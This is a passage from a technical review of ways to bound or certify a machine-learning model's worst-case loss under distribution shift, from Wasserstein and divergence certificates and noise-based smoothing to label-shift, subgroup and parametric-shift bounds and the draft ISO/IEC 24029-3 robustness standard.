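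For some models the bound is exact. Blanchet and colleagues review a theorem on linear classifiers with losses such as the hinge or logistic loss. If only the inputs may move and their movement is measured by straight-line distance, the worst-case loss equals the average loss plus the radius ρ times the length of the weight vector. For example, a weight vector of length 2 and a radius of 0.1 add 0.2 to the loss. An assessor can calculate this increase from the model's parameters without any search.

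### Error rates and the inputs nearest a mistake

The 0–1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary between a right and a wrong answer, so no finite L exists for it. The duality still applies. Let r(z) be the least cost of turning z into a pair that the model gets wrong, with r(z) = 0 if the model already gets z wrong. The adversary either pays for that move or stays put, so Blanchet and Murthy obtain

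$$\text{worst-case error rate}=\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho+\mathbb{E}_P\big[(1-\lambda\,r(Z))_+\big]\Big\}.$$

For a given radius, the worst-case error rate depends only on the distribution of the inputs' distances to the nearest error. Suppose the model gets 5% of the inputs wrong, another 10% lie at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest error, and the rest lie farther away. With a radius of 0.02, the adversary can move at most 0.02/0.5 = 4% of the inputs across the boundary, so the worst-case error rate is 9%. The formula gives the same rate at λ = 2, where the existing errors contribute 5%, inputs at a distance of 0.5 or more contribute nothing, and λρ adds 4%.

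For a test set of 10,000 photographs, the calculation amounts to sorting them by distance to the boundary. The total distance allowed is 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 units. The 500 photographs already misclassified don't need to move, and each of the next 1,000 must move 0.5, so the adversary can move 400 of them. Gao and Kleywegt describe the same greedy procedure, in which the points nearest the boundary move first and the last one may move only in part. Each further 0.01 of radius adds 2 points of error until the radius reaches 0.05 and the error rate 15%. After that, the adversary has to move inputs that lie farther from the boundary, and the error rate rises more slowly.

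This assumes that the radius limits the average distance inputs move. In a type-2 Wasserstein ball, the average *squared* distance is at most ρ². A radius of 0.02 then allows 0.0004/0.25 = 0.16% of the inputs to cross, and the worst-case error rate is 5.2%. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) contrasts the ordinary type-1 ball with the type-∞ ball, whose radius limits the largest move. With a limit of 0.02, no correct input in the example reaches an error, and the error rate stays at 5%.

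Gao and Kleywegt list the Prokhorov metric as another established choice. Its two-parameter version, the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, lets every input move by up to ε, except for a share δ that may move anywhere. The worst-case error rate is the share of test inputs within ε of an error, plus δ. In the example, this is 7% with ε = 0.4 and δ = 2%, and 17% with ε = 0.5 and the same δ. Such a ball suits a claim that most inputs change slightly and a few are corrupt.

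### Getting a bound for a neural network

These calculations need r(z), which nobody can compute exactly at scale for a deep network. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) proves that finding worst-case perturbations is NP-hard for networks with ReLU activations, the common kind whose response to an input has sharp kinks. Searching for nearby errors doesn't give a certificate, because the search may miss the nearest error and so overstate r(z), which makes the worst case look better than it is. A certificate needs a proven lower bound on r(z). Per-input certification supplies one by proving that the model's correct answer stays the same within some distance of a photograph. The assessor can then sort these proven distances instead of the exact values of r(z), but needs a separate proof for each photograph.

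Lipschitz constants give a limit that takes less computation. If no output score of the network changes by more than L per unit of distance, and the winning score leads the next by m, the nearest error is at least m/(2L) away. The simplest way to bound L is to bound how much each layer can stretch a distance and multiply the factors. With 50 layers and a factor of 1.5 each, the product is about 640 million. A lead of 3 then guarantees a distance of about two billionths, and the certified worst-case error reaches 100% at a radius barely above zero. Kumar and colleagues reject Lipschitz-based bounds for deep networks on these grounds. The constant has to cover the input where the network is most sensitive, even if the network is far less sensitive near real data.

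Sinha and colleagues work with the penalised form of the problem, in which λ is fixed and the adversary maximises ℓ(z′) − λc(z, z′), the loss minus a penalty for moving the input from z to z′. The function c is typically the squared distance. If the loss is *smooth*, meaning that its slope changes at no more than a known rate, and λ is at least that rate, this quantity has a single peak. Following the slope uphill from each test point then finds the peak value φ_λ quickly and reliably, and λρ plus the average of φ_λ is a bound for every radius ρ. The bound is exact for the sample when ρ equals the average of c over the moves found with that λ, and looser at other radii.

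However, the penalty for moving inputs can't fall below the smoothness rate, so the bound rises steeply at larger radii. Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness. Their method also requires smooth activations in place of ReLU, so many finished networks can't be certified without being altered and retrained. They note that computing second derivatives at each training point verifies the single-peak condition only approximately, so a strict proof needs an upper limit on the smoothness rate over all inputs. The certificate bounds a smooth training loss such as cross-entropy rather than the error rate. When the model gives a wrong answer, the correct class received at most half of the predicted probability, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. A certified average of 0.2 therefore limits the error rate to 29%.

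Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, avoid the smoothness condition by measuring distance between *features*, the numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. That layer is linear, so the nearest error in feature space has a closed formula. The scale of the features differs between networks, so they make distances comparable by dividing by the distance at which every input has moved to its nearest error. At a normalised distance of 1 the worst-case accuracy is zero by construction, although one model kept an accuracy between 75% and 90% on real shifts that they measured at 1.2. Using the certificate still requires knowing how far a new camera moves the features, and the distance between images doesn't bound that movement without a Lipschitz constant for the earlier layers.

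### Estimates for small radii

If an assessor needs an estimate rather than a proof, one gradient per test point is enough. Blanchet and colleagues sketch the argument. For a tiny move Δ the loss changes by about the slope of the loss times Δ, so the adversary moves each input in its steepest direction, and farther where the slope is greater. In a type-2 ball of radius ρ with straight-line distance, the worst case is then approximately

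$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[\|\nabla\ell\|^2\big]} .$$

With a root-mean-square slope of 0.8 and a radius of 0.1, the estimated rise in loss is 0.08. The corresponding formula for a divergence ball adds a multiple of the loss's standard deviation, so it penalises variation in the loss across inputs rather than steepness.

The approximation uses only the slope at the starting point, and the formula doesn't bound the resulting error. The 0–1 loss is an extreme case. It's flat everywhere except at the jump, so the formula predicts no rise at any radius. In the example above, however, the worst-case error rate rises from 5% to 9% over a type-1 ball of radius 0.02 or a type-2 ball of radius 0.1. Such estimates can help compare models or find the directions in which a model is fragile, but the true worst case may be higher.

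### Certifying a model that adds noise to its inputs

Kumar and colleagues change the model by adding random noise to each input before passing it to the network, so that a bound exists for any network. Let h̄(z) be the probability, over the noise, that the answer to z is right. They prove (Theorem 1) that if Q is within a Wasserstein distance ρ of P, the averages of h̄ under P and Q differ by at most ψ(ρ), where ψ depends only on the noise.

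The proof starts with two inputs a distance d apart. Noise turns each into a distribution over inputs, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most ψ(d), so the model's accuracies on the two inputs also differ by at most ψ(d). The proof then pairs the inputs of P with those of Q using the optimal transport plan, so the overall accuracies differ by at most the average of ψ(d) over the pairs. Because ψ is concave and nondecreasing, this average is at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(ρ).

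For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate,

$$\psi(\rho)=\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{\rho}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big)=2\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\rho}{2\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1 the argument of Φ is 0.1, and ψ is 0.080, or about 8 points of accuracy. The table gives further values.

| Noise σ | Loss of accuracy at radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
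|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 points | 68 points | 95 points |
| 0.5 | 8 points | 38 points | 68 points |
| 1 | 4 points | 20 points | 38 points |

If the noisy system is right 90% of the time on the test distribution and σ is 0.5, its accuracy is at least 82% throughout a ball of radius 0.1 and at least 52% throughout one of radius 0.5. For small radii, ψ is close to 0.4ρ/σ. The noise gives the system's accuracy a Lipschitz constant of about 0.4/σ, no matter how erratic the underlying network is.

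More noise lowers the penalty for shift, but it also makes inputs harder to recognise, so the starting accuracy drops. Kumar and colleagues limit this drop by training the network on noisy images. Their method needs only one noisy draw per test input. For a standard image network, they computed certificates at 99.9% confidence from 100,000 samples in about 25 seconds, using a Clopper–Pearson limit for the accuracy on the test distribution.

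The certificate applies only to the system with the noise, so it no longer holds if an operator removes the noise to regain accuracy. Keeping the certificate means accepting lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and possibly different answers to the same photograph.

The theorem also covers deliberate attacks. If an attacker alters images, the Wasserstein distance between the original and altered distributions is at most the average alteration per image. The attacker may leave difficult images alone and use the whole budget on easy ones, as in the sorting calculation above.

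### The distance function decides what the certificate covers

Straight-line distance between pixel values is a poor measure of many ordinary image changes. An image from CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset in these experiments, has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Moving it a distance of 0.5, spread evenly over these values, changes each by 0.009, or about two of the 256 pixel levels. At σ = 0.5, an average shift of this size lowers the guarantee by 38 points. A mild change of tint moves an image much farther, although people would still easily recognise the picture.

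Kumar and colleagues therefore define distance through a chosen transformation. For colour shifts, three parameters scale the red, green and blue channels by powers of two, after which the image is rescaled to a fixed maximum brightness. The parameters (1, −1, 0) double the red and halve the green relative to the blue. The distance between two images is the length of the shortest parameter vector that turns one into the other (√2 in this example), or infinity if none does. The noise then consists of random colour shifts, and the same ψ applies. The method requires that applying two transformations in a row be equivalent to applying one with their parameters added, which is true of colour shifts.

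If the cost function assigns an infinite distance to every change that isn't a colour shift, a Wasserstein ball of any finite radius excludes all such changes. If one photograph in a million also contains a smudge that no colour shift could produce, the Wasserstein distance is infinite and the certificate doesn't apply to that deployment. Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler balls likewise exclude any distribution that gives new inputs positive probability, however small. The Wasserstein ball admits new inputs only when its cost function allows the changes that produce them.

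Some choices of noise make the certified accuracy independent of the radius. For hue, which runs around a circle, Kumar and colleagues use noise whose distribution is unaffected by rotations of the circle. The noisy versions of an image and its hue-shifted copy then have the same distribution, so ψ is zero at every distance. The noise discards hue altogether, so the guarantee is useful only where the correct answer doesn't depend on hue.

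The distance must also include a cost for changing a label. Kumar and colleagues make this cost infinite, as do Sinha and colleagues when they certify against changes to inputs alone. The ball then excludes every deployment in which the correct answer to an unchanged input is different, for example because a hospital has revised its diagnostic criteria. A finite cost would include such cases but could greatly increase the worst-case error rate. In the earlier example, with 5% error and a radius of 0.02, a cost of 0.2 per changed label lets the adversary relabel 10% of the inputs, which raises the worst-case error rate from 9% to 15%. If every change costs 1, the Wasserstein distance becomes the total variation distance, and the worst-case error rate is the original 5% plus the radius, or 7%.

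If labels cannot change, the worst case over a large radius can include correct answers counted as errors. Kumar and colleagues call the result a covariate shift, but in a covariate shift the correct label depends on the input, whereas here each image keeps its original label even as the image changes. The difference is harmless for colour shifts, because a tinted photograph of a cat still shows a cat. With pixel distance and a large radius, however, a plan may turn a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog and keep the label "cat", so the model's answer of "dog" counts as an error.

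Inputs usually change in several ways at once. *Path-Space Model Risk via Signature-Induced Optimal Transport* (2026), which studies model risk for quantities that depend on whole paths over time, extends the duality to several cost functions, each with its own budget. It also allows infinite costs, whereas Blanchet and Murthy's original theorem assumes finite costs. Weak duality still holds with one multiplier for each budget, so an assessor could limit the average colour shift and the average change in brightness separately instead of adding unlike quantities into a single radius.

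An assessor can do this only for changes that someone has written down as a formula. Kumar and colleagues say that distance functions fixed in advance may not suit more complicated shifts, such as changes in weather patterns, user preferences and facial expressions, which they leave for future work.

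## Bounds for specified kinds of shift only

A hospital that adopts a diagnostic model may order more blood tests than the hospital that supplied the test data, but it won't test every healthy patient and none of the sick ones. A ball around the joint distribution of inputs and answers can contain both changes. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, warn that such balls may be overly conservative. They want sets that are realistic, simple to specify and causally interpretable.

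The assessor then states which parts of the data distribution can change, holds the rest fixed, and bounds the loss over the allowed changes. In the photograph example, holding the error rate within each kind of photograph constant lowered the chi-square limit from 17.3% to 9.6%. The dispute is about when an assessor may assume that part of the distribution stays fixed.

### Changes in how common each class is

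Under *label shift*, the class frequencies change while the inputs within each class stay the same. A disease may become twice as common, for example, without any change in its symptoms. If R_k is the model's average loss on class k and π_k is the share of that class in use, the expected loss is the sum of π_k R_k. The labelled test set supplies the R_k, so the worst case is

$$\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_k \pi_k R_k ,$$

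where Π is the set of class frequencies that the assessor considers possible. The search involves only as many numbers as there are classes.

Suppose three classes make up 70%, 25% and 5% of the test data, and the model's error rates on them are 2%, 5% and 30%. The average error rate is 4.15%. If no class can become more than twice as common, the worst mix doubles the two harder classes to 50% and 10% and leaves 40% for the easiest, which gives an error rate of 6.3%. If the same cap applied to each input-answer pair instead, every error could become twice as likely, and the worst-case error rate would be 8.3%.

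*Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) defines Π as the mixes within a Kullback–Leibler radius of the observed frequencies and trains models against the worst mix in Π. With an infinite radius, the worst mix contains only the class with the highest loss, and the method reduces to an older minimax criterion. In the example, that gives 30%.

Because the loss is linear in the class mix π, an assessor can compute the worst mix directly. Weber and colleagues instead compared their general Hellinger certificate with 100,000 random class mixes on the CIFAR-10 and Yelp datasets. They acknowledge that random mixes may miss the worst one, which would explain part of the gap they found.

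The class error rates also need confidence limits. If the rarest class has 50 of 1,000 test examples and the model misclassifies 15 of those 50, the 95% interval for that class's error rate is about 18% to 45%. The worst-case class mix puts extra weight on this class, so adding test examples from it tightens the bound most.

Once the model is in use, an operator can estimate π without labels. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) uses the confusion matrix, which records how often the model gives each answer for each class. Multiplying the frequencies of the model's current answers by the inverse of this matrix gives an estimate of the class frequencies, and weighting the R_k by these gives an estimate of the current loss. The estimate is wrong if the inputs within a class have changed, for instance because a new variant of the disease causes different symptoms.

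### Changes in which inputs occur

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and correct answers doesn't. Let r(x) be the model's average loss on inputs equal to x. The model's average loss after the shift is the average of r over the new inputs. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) considers sets of input distributions defined by a limit on either the ratio of new to old probability or an f-divergence. The reweighting formulas still apply, with r(X) in place of the loss.

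How much this lowers the bound depends on why the model errs. If the answers are noisy and the model has the same 5% chance of error on every input, r is constant and no shift in the input distribution can raise the error rate. But if each input has a single correct answer, as most photographs do, r(x) is either 0 or 1. The adversary can then upweight the inputs the model gets wrong, and the worst case in the earlier chi-square ball is still 17.3%. For such data the assumption alone does not lower the bound, and the assessor has to restrict the shift to something coarser than the full input.

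Wasserstein balls have a covariate-shift version too. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the Lipschitz bound to it, taking the constant from the network's parameters or from verification software. The paper keeps covariate shift as a separate assumption because software can verify how strongly a network reacts to its inputs, but not whether the correct answer for each input will stay the same.

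Li and colleagues, as described earlier, restrict the shift to chosen attributes, here called W. If μ(W) is the average loss among examples with attributes W, the worst case over subgroups of share at least α is

$$\inf_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(W)-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},$$

the average of the highest share α of the values of μ(W).

They tested whether this number helps to choose a model for future data, using satellite images in 62 land-use categories. Four models classified 59% to 61% of images from the years up to 2013 correctly. A DenseNet trained with a penalty meant to make it robust across regions had the lowest average loss. A model based on CLIP, an image model pre-trained on 400 million captioned pictures, had the lowest worst-subgroup loss over location, year and cloud cover. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time and the others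 51% to 53%. On images from Africa, it was right 38% of the time and the others 31% to 33%. This shows that the method ranked the models well on one dataset, but not that the later losses stayed under the bound.

Small subgroups also make the estimate less certain, because its error grows in proportion to 1/α. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a large study of patient subpopulations, reports imprecise estimates where groups were small and events rare. It also reports that the best achievable performance differs between groups. The group with the highest loss may therefore be the hardest to predict, and another model might do no better on it.

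### Holding the patients fixed while practice changes

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, studied how a diagnostic model would perform if clinicians ordered tests differently for the same patients. When they searched over all changes in the input distribution, the worst case had a very different age distribution, which a change in test ordering could not cause.

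Their method therefore sorts the variables into three groups. The variables U, such as age and disease status, keep their distribution. The variables W, such as whether a clinician ordered the test, may change for given U. All other variables depend on U and W as before. The worst case is

$$\sup_{0\le h\le 1}\ \tfrac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[h(U,W)\,\mu(U,W)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_P[h(U,W)\mid U]=\alpha ,$$

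where h(U, W) is the fraction of cases that the adversary keeps. The constraint makes it keep the same share α at every value of U, so the mix of patients doesn't change. Within each value of U it keeps the cases with the highest average loss. If U is empty, this is the worst subgroup of Li and colleagues.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Their data covered 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, and they evaluated the model on 10,000 held-out patients. Clinicians ordered a certain lab test for 11% of patients at that hospital and 23% at a second hospital in the same network with similar patients. In the worst subsample containing 39% of the evaluation patients, the rate was also 23%, and the model's accuracy at the second hospital roughly equalled the estimate for that subsample. In smaller subsamples,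 test orders were less closely tied to sepsis, so the researchers expect the model to perform worse at hospitals that test patients indiscriminately.

The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one pair of hospitals, and the assessor had to know the second hospital's ordering rate to pick the share. Accuracy is also a lenient measure here. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a model that never predicted it would be 97.9% accurate.

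Li and colleagues dispute the proof behind the confidence intervals because the method estimates the threshold η separately for each U and, in their view, doesn't correct for errors in that estimate. However, the true threshold minimises the expression being estimated, so a small error in the threshold has only a second-order effect, and this objection probably doesn't invalidate the intervals.

Thams and colleagues object that a worst subsample can be absurd even with U held fixed. They simulate a hospital that tests 73% of its sick patients and 27% of its healthy ones. In the worst 20% subsample, every healthy patient has had the test and no sick patient has. Such a subsample exists because 27% of the healthy patients were tested and 27% of the sick ones were not, and both shares exceed 20%.

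### Shifts described by a few parameters

To exclude such cases, Thams and colleagues describe the change itself with a few numbers. In the testing example, O = 1 means that a clinician ordered the test, A is age and Y is 1 for a sick patient. The shifted ordering rate is

$$\operatorname{logit}\mathbb{P}_\delta(O=1\mid A,Y)=\operatorname{logit}\mathbb{P}(O=1\mid A,Y)+\delta_0(1-Y)+\delta_1 Y ,$$

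where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The two parameters raise or lower the odds of a test for healthy and for sick patients. An assessor can limit their size, and can also limit their difference so that testing of the two groups rises and falls together. The distributions of age and disease stay the same, as does the distribution of test results for given age and disease.

The loss under any one shift is a reweighted average over the test data. The weights can be very large, though, and finding the worst δ is hard in general because the loss can have many local peaks. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near δ = 0 by

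$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell]\approx\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\delta^\top g+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta ,$$

where g and H are built from covariances, under the test distribution, between the loss and the shifting variables. An efficient algorithm finds the largest value of this expression over all δ up to a given length.

Suppose a hospital tests 11% of patients regardless of age or disease, and a model errs on 12% of the tested patients and 3% of the others, for an overall error rate of 3.99%. Adding 0.88 to every patient's log-odds of being tested raises the testing rate to 23% and the error rate to 5.07%. The approximation gives an error rate of 5.03%.

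They also tested the method on a classifier that infers gender from artificial faces, produced by an image generator with known attributes. The shift's 31 parameters governed how attributes such as baldness and lipstick vary with age and gender. Within a radius of 2, the shifts that the approximation selected lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. A direct search over reweighted averages took about two hundred times as long and found shifts that lowered accuracy only to 88.9%.

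The approximation predicted 86.3% for its own shifts. This was conservative, but the approximation is not guaranteed to be conservative in every case. The paper bounds the approximation's error for a shift in a single variable, and that bound depends on covariances under the shifted distributions. The search also maximises the approximate loss instead of the true loss, so it may miss a worse shift. An assessor who needs a certificate would have to add an allowance for both problems.

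### Bounds for the next site

In many deployments, the assessor doesn't know which hospital, city or user the model will serve next. Najafi and colleagues treat each site as a random draw from a population of sites, which they call a *meta-distribution* because each draw is itself a distribution of data. Each site evaluates the model on its own data and reports only the loss, so a hospital, for example, doesn't have to share patient records.

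Their basic theorem concerns unseen sites from the same population. Suppose K sites report losses R̂_k between 0 and 1, each from n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all thresholds t at once, the share of sites in the population whose true loss is t or more is at most

$$\frac1K\,\#\Big\{k:\ \hat R_k\ge t-\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln((K+1)/\delta)}{2n}}\Big\}+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(2(K+1)/\delta)}{2K}} .$$

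The first square root accounts for the finite data at each site, and the second for the finite number of sites. With 100 hospitals, 1,000 patients in each and 95% confidence, they are about 6 and 20 percentage points. If none of the 100 hospitals reports an error rate above 9%, the theorem guarantees that at most about a fifth of all hospitals have an error rate above 15.2%. More patients per hospital would shrink only the first square root. The second would be 7 points with 1,000 hospitals and 55 with ten.

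A further theorem covers a new population whose f-divergence from the sampled one is limited. The server reweights the reported losses to find the worst average, much as the earlier certificates reweight photographs, and adds allowances for sampling error. If site error rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the worst average within a chi-square radius of 0.32 is at most 6.1% before those allowances. The radius limits how far the mix of sites can shift, and the bound does not cover kinds of site that the original population lacks.

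For new kinds of site, Najafi and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance between populations. The server splits the total radius among the sites, each site computes its worst-case loss within its share, and the server searches for the split that gives the highest loss. Citing Sinha and colleagues, they describe each site's calculation as convex, but for neural networks this is true only under the smoothness conditions described earlier. Without those conditions, a site may underestimate its worst-case loss.

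The experiments used 1,000 simulated clients with 1,000 images each, taken from public datasets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Random transformations and uneven class mixes made the clients differ. Bounds computed from 500 clients held for the other 500, and further certificates held for new populations with different image resolutions and colours. The simulation drew its clients at random, as the theorem requires, but hospitals that agree to share results may differ from those that don't, which the theorem doesn't account for.

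### Whether the fixed part stays fixed

Every restricted bound can fail if the assessor leaves out a variable that changes. Thams and colleagues warn that the worst-case loss may then be "overly optimistic and misleading". This problem matters most for bounds that assume a stable relation between inputs and answers, because there is evidence that this relation often changes.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, studied natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. They found that changes in the relation between inputs and answers were the most common kind, and the main one in about 80% of 169 pairs of training and target populations. Robustness benchmarks had focused instead on changes in the inputs.

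*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) offers the explanation that tabular datasets often lack relevant variables. Suppose a model predicts whether people earn above a threshold. Among people with the same recorded job and education, 60% of city residents and 20% of rural residents do. The test data contain equal numbers of both but don't record where people live, so 40% of this group earn above the threshold. The model answers "no" for the whole group and is wrong 40% of the time. In a region where 90% of the group live in cities, it is wrong 56% of the time. A covariate-shift bound keeps the group's error rate at 40% at every radius, because everyone in the group has the same recorded inputs.

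*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) points out that shifts in computer vision, by contrast, mostly affect the inputs, because people label different images consistently. For tabular data, it assembled 7,650 shifts between locations from three datasets on income, mobility and public health coverage, and it warns that the original data may reveal little about the target population. Much of the tabular evidence comes from US census data, where states differ in many unrecorded ways, so the 80% needn't apply to laboratory measurements or sensor readings.

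Liu and colleagues later revised the study as *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, with 60,000 configurations that included distributionally robust training. According to this version, the type of model and its tuning affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius. That result is about training, so it doesn't show that the choice of set matters little when assessing a model.

Defenders of restricted sets can reply that an assessor who expects the relation to change can include that change. Adding residence to the recorded attributes turns the income example into an ordinary change of mix. If the missing variable is unknown, the assessor can include the correct answer among the variables allowed to shift. Li and colleagues did this with the satellite images, and the estimated worst-case losses rose considerably. This remedy therefore gives up part of the advantage that restricted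 sets have over a general ball.

Restricted sets built by reweighting are also limited to conditions in the test data. Subbaswamy and colleagues say that one can't reliably estimate a model's performance in intensive care from emergency-department records, because some events occur only in intensive care. Chi-square and Kullback–Leibler balls have the same limit, but unlike restricted sets, they include small shifts of kinds that nobody listed.

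An assessor can combine the two by assuming that a share γ of the deployment data may be anything and that the rest come from a distribution in the restricted set. If C is the restricted bound on the error rate, the combined bound is (1 − γ)C + γ. With C = 6.3% and γ = 2%, it is 8.2%. The extra 1.9 percentage points cover a few unforeseen cases. The combined bound wouldn't cover the income example, where the unrecorded change affects a whole group of people, unless that group were a very small part of the population.

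## What robustness standards ask for

The engineers who write robustness standards also start by naming the changes a model must withstand, but they require a test under each change instead of a bound on the model's loss over a set of distributions. The assessor describes the conditions of use, collects data for each one, sets the largest acceptable drop in performance before testing the model, and repeats the test once the model is in use. The engineers' reasoning is that performance under a known condition can be measured directly, and that someone on site can usually recognise the condition when it occurs.

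The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods for assessing neural networks, sets out this procedure in detail. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) circulated the December 2025 text for comment. The draft uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Its requirements cover what the assessor has to define, measure and document. It contains no numerical threshold for any application, so each developer chooses its own and justifies it in writing.

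### Domains and conditions

The procedure starts from the *domain*, a described region of possible inputs that the model is meant to handle. The clause on robustness during the life cycle gives two ways to find the conditions that matter. In the top-down method, the developer of a self-driving car divides the driving environment into weather, lighting and road conditions and derives the possible disturbances from each. In the bottom-up method, the developer collects failures from the field and groups them into categories that nobody had foreseen. ISO recommends using the top-down method at the start of a project and describing each disturbance's type, variability and intensity.

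The draft separates *in-domain* robustness from *out-of-distribution* robustness. For a system that transcribes German as spoken in Germany, background voices, a cheap microphone and rare loanwords are in-domain difficulties. Austrian German is outside the intended domain. Testing on it shows Austrian users what to expect, though it doesn't make the system suitable for them. The out-of-distribution category also includes familiar inputs in new proportions, such as a different mix of male and female speakers.

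The draft doesn't apply this distinction consistently. Its general clause places changed proportions outside the domain, yet the clause on in-domain assessment defines "distribution-shift robustness" as performance on data from a different distribution than the training data. Two assessors could therefore classify the same shift differently. The definition also treats shift as a change from the training distribution, whereas a certificate is centred on the test distribution. If the test data already differ from the training data, a good test result meets the definition without showing how the model will perform if the distribution changes again in use.

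A domain contains inputs but no probabilities. In the photograph example, day, dusk and night scenes all belong to the domain both before and after the change that raised the error rate from 5% to 9.4%. The clause on verification and validation therefore requires the assessor to compare the model's performance on each part of the domain with its own threshold. If the model meets error limits of 3% by day, 12% at dusk and 40% at night, its average error rate is at most 10.8% for the mix in use (60%, 25% and 15%) and at most 40% for any mix. Separate limits therefore bound the error over a set of distributions, as long as the distribution of photographs within each kind stays the same.

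### Thresholds and measurements

The draft describes five kinds of assessment. Three end in a decision against a preset threshold, and two produce scores for comparing models.

| Method | What the assessor measures | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The difference in performance between normal and changed conditions | Robust if the drop is below the threshold |
| Targeted test | The share of test cases that fail a stated check | Robust if the share is below the threshold |
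| Statistical reliability engineering | The estimated probability that a change breaks a required property | Robust if the probability is below a critical value |
| Separability metrics | The estimated smallest change that alters the model's answer | Comparison of models |
| Curvature analysis | The curvature of the surface formed by the network's outputs | Comparison of models |

ISO requires the developer to set the threshold before the assessment, based on the task, domain, use case and accepted good practice. Otherwise, a developer who has seen the results could choose a threshold that the model passes. The draft weakens this protection, because a developer who sets no threshold at the start of the project can derive one during development from the model's baseline performance.

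The rule for performance drops compares the measured drop with the threshold and sets no confidence level. Suppose the model's error rate is 5% in clear weather, the permitted increase is 10 points, and it misclassifies 28 of 200 photographs taken in fog. The measured error rate in fog is 14%, an increase of 9 points, so the model passes. But the 95% interval for 28 errors in 200 runs from roughly 10% to 19%, so the true increase could be 14 points. A careful assessor would test more photographs or require the upper end of the interval to meet the threshold.

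The drop in performance also doesn't reflect the starting level. A model that errs on 30% of photographs in all weather has a drop of zero and counts as robust, whereas one whose error rate rises from 2% to 13% fails a 10-point threshold. The draft treats performance and robustness as separate properties, so the assessor must set a separate requirement on accuracy. The worst-case expected loss does include the starting level.

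Targeted tests suit input changes that a programmer can generate. With the CheckList method, an assessor of a text classifier swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typos, or appends a random web address to a social media post, and counts how often the answer changes. For a sentiment classifier, the assessor adds a cheerful phrase and checks that the "positive" score doesn't fall by more than a set amount. These tests compare the model's answers with one another, so they don't need labelled inputs, but they can't detect a model that gives the same wrong answer before and after the change.

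### Estimated probabilities of failure

Statistical reliability engineering estimates the probability that a random disturbance of a given input breaks a required property, such as the model's answer staying the same. Plain sampling needs many trials when failures are rare. If *n* random disturbances cause no failure, the assessor can conclude at 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials.

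*Multi-level splitting*, one of the methods in the draft, needs fewer samples. The assessor scores how close each disturbed input comes to a failure, keeps the closest tenth, generates new disturbances from those, and repeats. If the model fails only after six rounds, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

ISO contrasts these methods with formal verification and calls them "not sound". A method is *sound* if it never declares that a property holds when it doesn't. A sampling method can miss the disturbances that cause failures, so a pass may be wrong, although any failure it finds is a real counterexample. In the same clause, ISO credits the methods with being able to explore the entire input space. That is generous, because samples can come from anywhere in the space but cover very little of it when each input has thousands of values. The certificates in earlier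 sections also depend on a sample, but their proofs limit the probability of a false result to a stated level, such as 1%.

The clause on reliability engineering also suggests two measures of a model's uncertainty. *Shannon entropy* is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on a single answer. *Monte Carlo dropout* switches off random parts of the network and records how much the answer varies from run to run. The draft treats low values of either as signs of robustness, but neither measures how often the model is wrong. A network trained mostly on daylight scenes may assign 99% probability to a wrong answer for every night photograph and still have low entropy.

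Separability metrics estimate how far an input can move before the model changes its answer. In the draft's example, the assessor samples the network's behaviour near an input and estimates its steepest local response using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. This estimate gives a safe distance in the same way as the Lipschitz constants discussed earlier. The sampling may miss the steepest direction, so this "lower bound" is an unproven estimate. ISO advises using such scores only to compare models, not to assess one model in absolute terms. It gives the same advice for curvature analysis, which assumes that a simpler output surface makes a network more robust.

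None of these methods bounds a model's expected loss over a set of distributions. None of the 18 titles in the draft's bibliography refers to such bounds either, although researchers had published such certificates several years earlier.

### Data that represent a condition

In a statistical test, the data define the condition being tested. If an assessor writes "fog" in the test plan, the result applies to the kinds of fog in the test photographs. ISO therefore requires the assessor to document and justify how the data were selected, generated or altered.

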